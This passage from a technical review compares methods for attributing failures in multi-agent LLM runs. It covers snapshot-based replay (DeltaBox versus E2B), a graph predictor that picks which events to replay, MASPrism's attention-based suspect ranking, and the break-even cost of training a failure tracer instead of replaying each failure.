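| E2B (snapshots of a virtual machine) | 1.07 s | 0.42 s |
| CubeSandbox (snapshots of a virtual machine) | 0.84 s | 0.64 s |
| DeltaBox | 0.011 s | 0.002 s |

DeltaBox saves while the agent waits for the language model, so saving does not delay the agent. In the slowest method, re-executing actions takes 51 percent of the restore time, and restarting the agent and reloading its indexes takes 45 percent.

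At these speeds, the 660 restorations in the full test would take 2.6 hours by re-execution, about five minutes with E2B and just over a second with DeltaBox. The re-execution estimate is probably too low for a 66-step run, since the search paths in the experiment had at most 15 steps.

However, the agents still have to generate the 22,110 steps. If each takes five seconds, that is 31 hours, though replays can run in parallel. Dong and colleagues designed DeltaBox for tree search, where an agent goes back after almost every step. In that setting, saving and restoring took 42 percent of the time with E2B and 46 percent with CubeSandbox. A replay for failure attribution restores only once and then continues for dozens of steps. Replacing re-execution with any snapshot system is therefore worthwhile, but making an already fast snapshot faster saves little.

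The frozen copies also use memory, which grew 4.7-fold within 28 checkpoints when no limit was set. DeltaBox can discard the copies and restore from disk in about 9 milliseconds. It can also skip checkpoints after steps that only read files, which were 77 percent of the steps in one test. It cannot undo a write to a remote database, and it does not help with failures recorded before the developer installed it, because it has to save the checkpoints during the original run.

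### Predicting which replays would matter

Replaying fewer steps saves more. In June 2026, *Knowledge-Based Zero-Replay Debugging of Multi-Agent LLM Traces* proposed predicting the result of a replay from the record alone, so that a developer who can run only five replays, for example, knows which steps to replay.

The method turns the record into a graph. Each event, such as a message, a tool call or a write to shared memory, becomes a node, and edges show which events feed into which others. The method uses the graph to compute 13 features for each event, including how central the event is, whether messages have to pass through it, whether later steps use what it stored, how new its content is and how much the agents disagree there. A small model made of 400 decision trees then ranks the events. This takes milliseconds on an ordinary processor and requires no calls to a language model.

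To train the model, the researchers needed replays. They removed each event in turn, replayed the rest and measured the effect:

effect = change in outcome + λₛ × change in state + λₗ × change in the course of the run

where λₛ and λₗ are fixed weights. The data contained 163,815 events from 37 families of traces. Most came from question-answering, arithmetic, summarisation and programming datasets that the researchers had converted into replayable traces.

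The main score is the share of the five highest-effect events that a method includes in its list of five. "Active replay" uses its budget to test a pool of candidates.

| Method | Replays per trace | Share found |
|---|---|---|
| Last five events | 0 | 0.29 |
| Five random events | 0 | 0.45 |
| Five most central events | 0 | 0.65 |
| Weighted sum of the 13 features | 0 | 0.73 |
| Active replay | 11.8 | 0.91 |

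The weighted sum reached 80 percent of active replay's score without any replays of the new trace. In a second evaluation, the decision trees scored 0.93 on families absent from their training data, compared with 0.73 for the weighted sum.

The trees can't be compared directly with active replay, because the second evaluation had no score for active replay and seems to have been easier. The most central events scored 0.74 there, compared with 0.65 in the first evaluation. The weighted sum also lost its lead over centrality in the second evaluation, but the trees still had a large advantage over both.

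On held-out families, the weighted sum found none of the important events in MBPP programming traces and 23 percent in GSM8K arithmetic traces, while the trees found 100 and 98 percent. Elsewhere in the paper, the weighted sum scores 1.00 on MBPP, so its failures may depend on which families it was trained on. The trees did slightly worse than the weighted sum on three families, all from StrategyQA's yes-or-no questions. The researchers also tried to predict from a trace's structure when centrality alone would be enough, but following those predictions gave worse results than always using the weighted sum.

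On traces from a live agent using the small model Qwen3-1.7B, the predictor's ranking had an average correlation of 0.55 with the ranking from replay, compared with 0.29 for centrality. Active replay found all the important events in these traces with 7 to 11 replays per trace. Replay is the better choice for a developer who can run that many.

An event can also have a large effect without being responsible for the failure. In the bus run, removing the orchestrator's first request would change everything that follows, although the request was fine. Finding such events raises a method's score. To learn which correction would make the run succeed, a developer would have to retrain the predictor on replays with corrections. The study's replays were also deterministic, so the training labels did not reflect the randomness that affects real agents.

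In the paper's test on Who&When, a baseline that always named the longest step as the cause of failure was right in 19.0 percent of the Magentic-One logs, the same score as Claude Sonnet 4.

### MASPrism: suspects from reading alone

A language model that diagnoses a failure first processes the record, then writes its answer one token at a time. *MASPrism* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) skips the writing and uses numbers that the model computes while processing the record. The model, Qwen3-0.6B, has less than a tenth of AgenTracer-8B's parameters and needs no training on failures.

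MASPrism reads the record twice. In the first pass, it sees only the beginning of each step. It measures how surprising each step's text is to the model and treats the most surprising steps, with a preference for those that mention errors, as symptoms. It then checks which earlier steps the model attends to while reading the symptoms and keeps the top five as candidates. In the second pass, it restores the full text of the symptoms and candidates, leaves the other steps shortened and scores the earlier steps again. For a symptom m and an earlier step k, the score is

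s(k, m) = (attention from m to k / average attention from m) × (1 + max(0, Nₘ − Nₖ))

where N is the average surprise per token. The score is highest for an unremarkable step that a strange later step depends on. MASPrism adds the scores over all symptoms and gives a bonus to steps that rank highly for several of them.

As in SOAP, attention moves suspicion from a late symptom, such as the crash in the bus run, to an earlier step.

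MASPrism identified the labelled step in 16 of the 58 Magentic-One logs (27.59 percent), four more than AgenTracer-8B, and in 36.51 percent of the logs from assembled teams. SOAP, which uses related signals from a model with 9 billion parameters, scored higher on both sets of logs. Without its second pass, MASPrism found only 3 of the 58 labelled steps in the long Magentic-One runs.

On the Magentic-One logs, MASPrism took 2.66 seconds and 7,066 input tokens per log. *Abduct, Act, Predict*, running on the much larger GLM-5.1, took 17.82 seconds, 17,748 input tokens and 620 output tokens. The difference in time partly reflects the equipment, because MASPrism ran on a local graphics processor and GLM-5.1 was accessed through a hosted service. The token counts do not depend on the equipment, and each token also takes far less computation to process on MASPrism's small model.

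MASPrism needs an open-weight model, since hosted services rarely expose attention weights. Liu and colleagues describe its ranking as a guide to where to look, not proof of cause. They tested it only on failed runs, so its false-alarm rate on successful runs is unknown.

### Replaying a shortlist

A ranking is more useful when replay can check it. Testing five suspects instead of all 66 steps, with the same repeats and placebos, takes about 1,675 new steps, the equivalent of 25 complete runs instead of 335. Any judge or tracer could supply the list, and a small network such as StepFinder, by Zhu and colleagues, would need little compute to do so.

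A shortlist reduces the amount of replay needed only if it includes the step that caused the failure. In a preliminary test, Liu and colleagues ranked earlier steps by the attention they received from the five most surprising steps. The top five included the labelled step in 64.7 percent of the Magentic-One logs that were short enough to process whole. For assembled teams, the figure was 96.4 percent, but those logs average fewer than nine steps, so five steps cover more than half of a typical log.

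Replaying only a shortlist of suspected steps can rule out a wrongly suspected step, but it cannot find one missing from the list. It can therefore show that a repair works, but not that the repaired step is the decisive error. DoVer's edits have the same limitation.

A sensible approach is to test each suspected cause with a few replays and save the rest for corrections that succeed. The final comparison should use fresh replays, because the correction was chosen partly for its early successes and counting them again would exaggerate its effect. Several corrections at the same step can share one set of placebos.

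### Paying for labels once

Replay costs money for every failure, while most of a tracer's cost comes before its first diagnosis. Zhang and colleagues had to collect and label thousands of runs, then train AgenTracer-8B on a server with eight H100 graphics processors. Each diagnosis then takes one model call. Supervising a run live costs more. In *ReplayRCA*, the supervisor made an average of 17 decisions per run, each in a separate call.

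If labelling costs L, a replay diagnosis costs r and a tracer's diagnosis costs c, the tracer becomes cheaper after

n = L / (r − c)

failures. Suppose all runs are equally long and a planted error costs about two runs per label, one for the original success and one for two attempts at half a run each. Two thousand labels then cost 4,000 runs. Compared with DoVer's six runs per failure, the tracer pays for itself after about 670 failures. If each label instead comes from a search that succeeds at step 10 of 66, the cost is about ten runs per label, and the tracer needs about 3,300 failures. These estimates leave out training and the many runs that produce no label.

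The comparison also overrates the tracer by treating its diagnosis as equal to one from replay, even though AgenTracer-8B often missed the labelled step on Who&When. A tracer is more useful for choosing a few suspect steps to replay than for replacing replay.

Changing the tracer's own base model requires new training but no new labels. Changing the agents is a bigger problem because it can change which agent or step causes a failure. If the bus team gets a coder that always checks the file's columns, the old labels remain correct for the old team, but a tracer trained on them may still identify the searcher as the cause. Chen and colleagues found that the agents responsible for failures and the position of the decisive step vary considerably between systems. Liao and Liang found that even fine-tuning the same agent can change where it needs a repair.

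A tracer may still work after small changes to the system. MaAS, a system that AgenTracer-8B had not been trained on, got better results after receiving its feedback, but this is only weak evidence that its diagnoses transfer. A developer who replaces a model, adds a tool or gives an agent a new role could test the old tracer on a few dozen new failures, replaying only a shortlist of steps from each. For 30 failures, this would take about 750 runs, far fewer than a new set of labels would need. The shortlist needs to include some steps that the tracer did not suggest, or the test will miss the culprits that the tracer no longer recognises.
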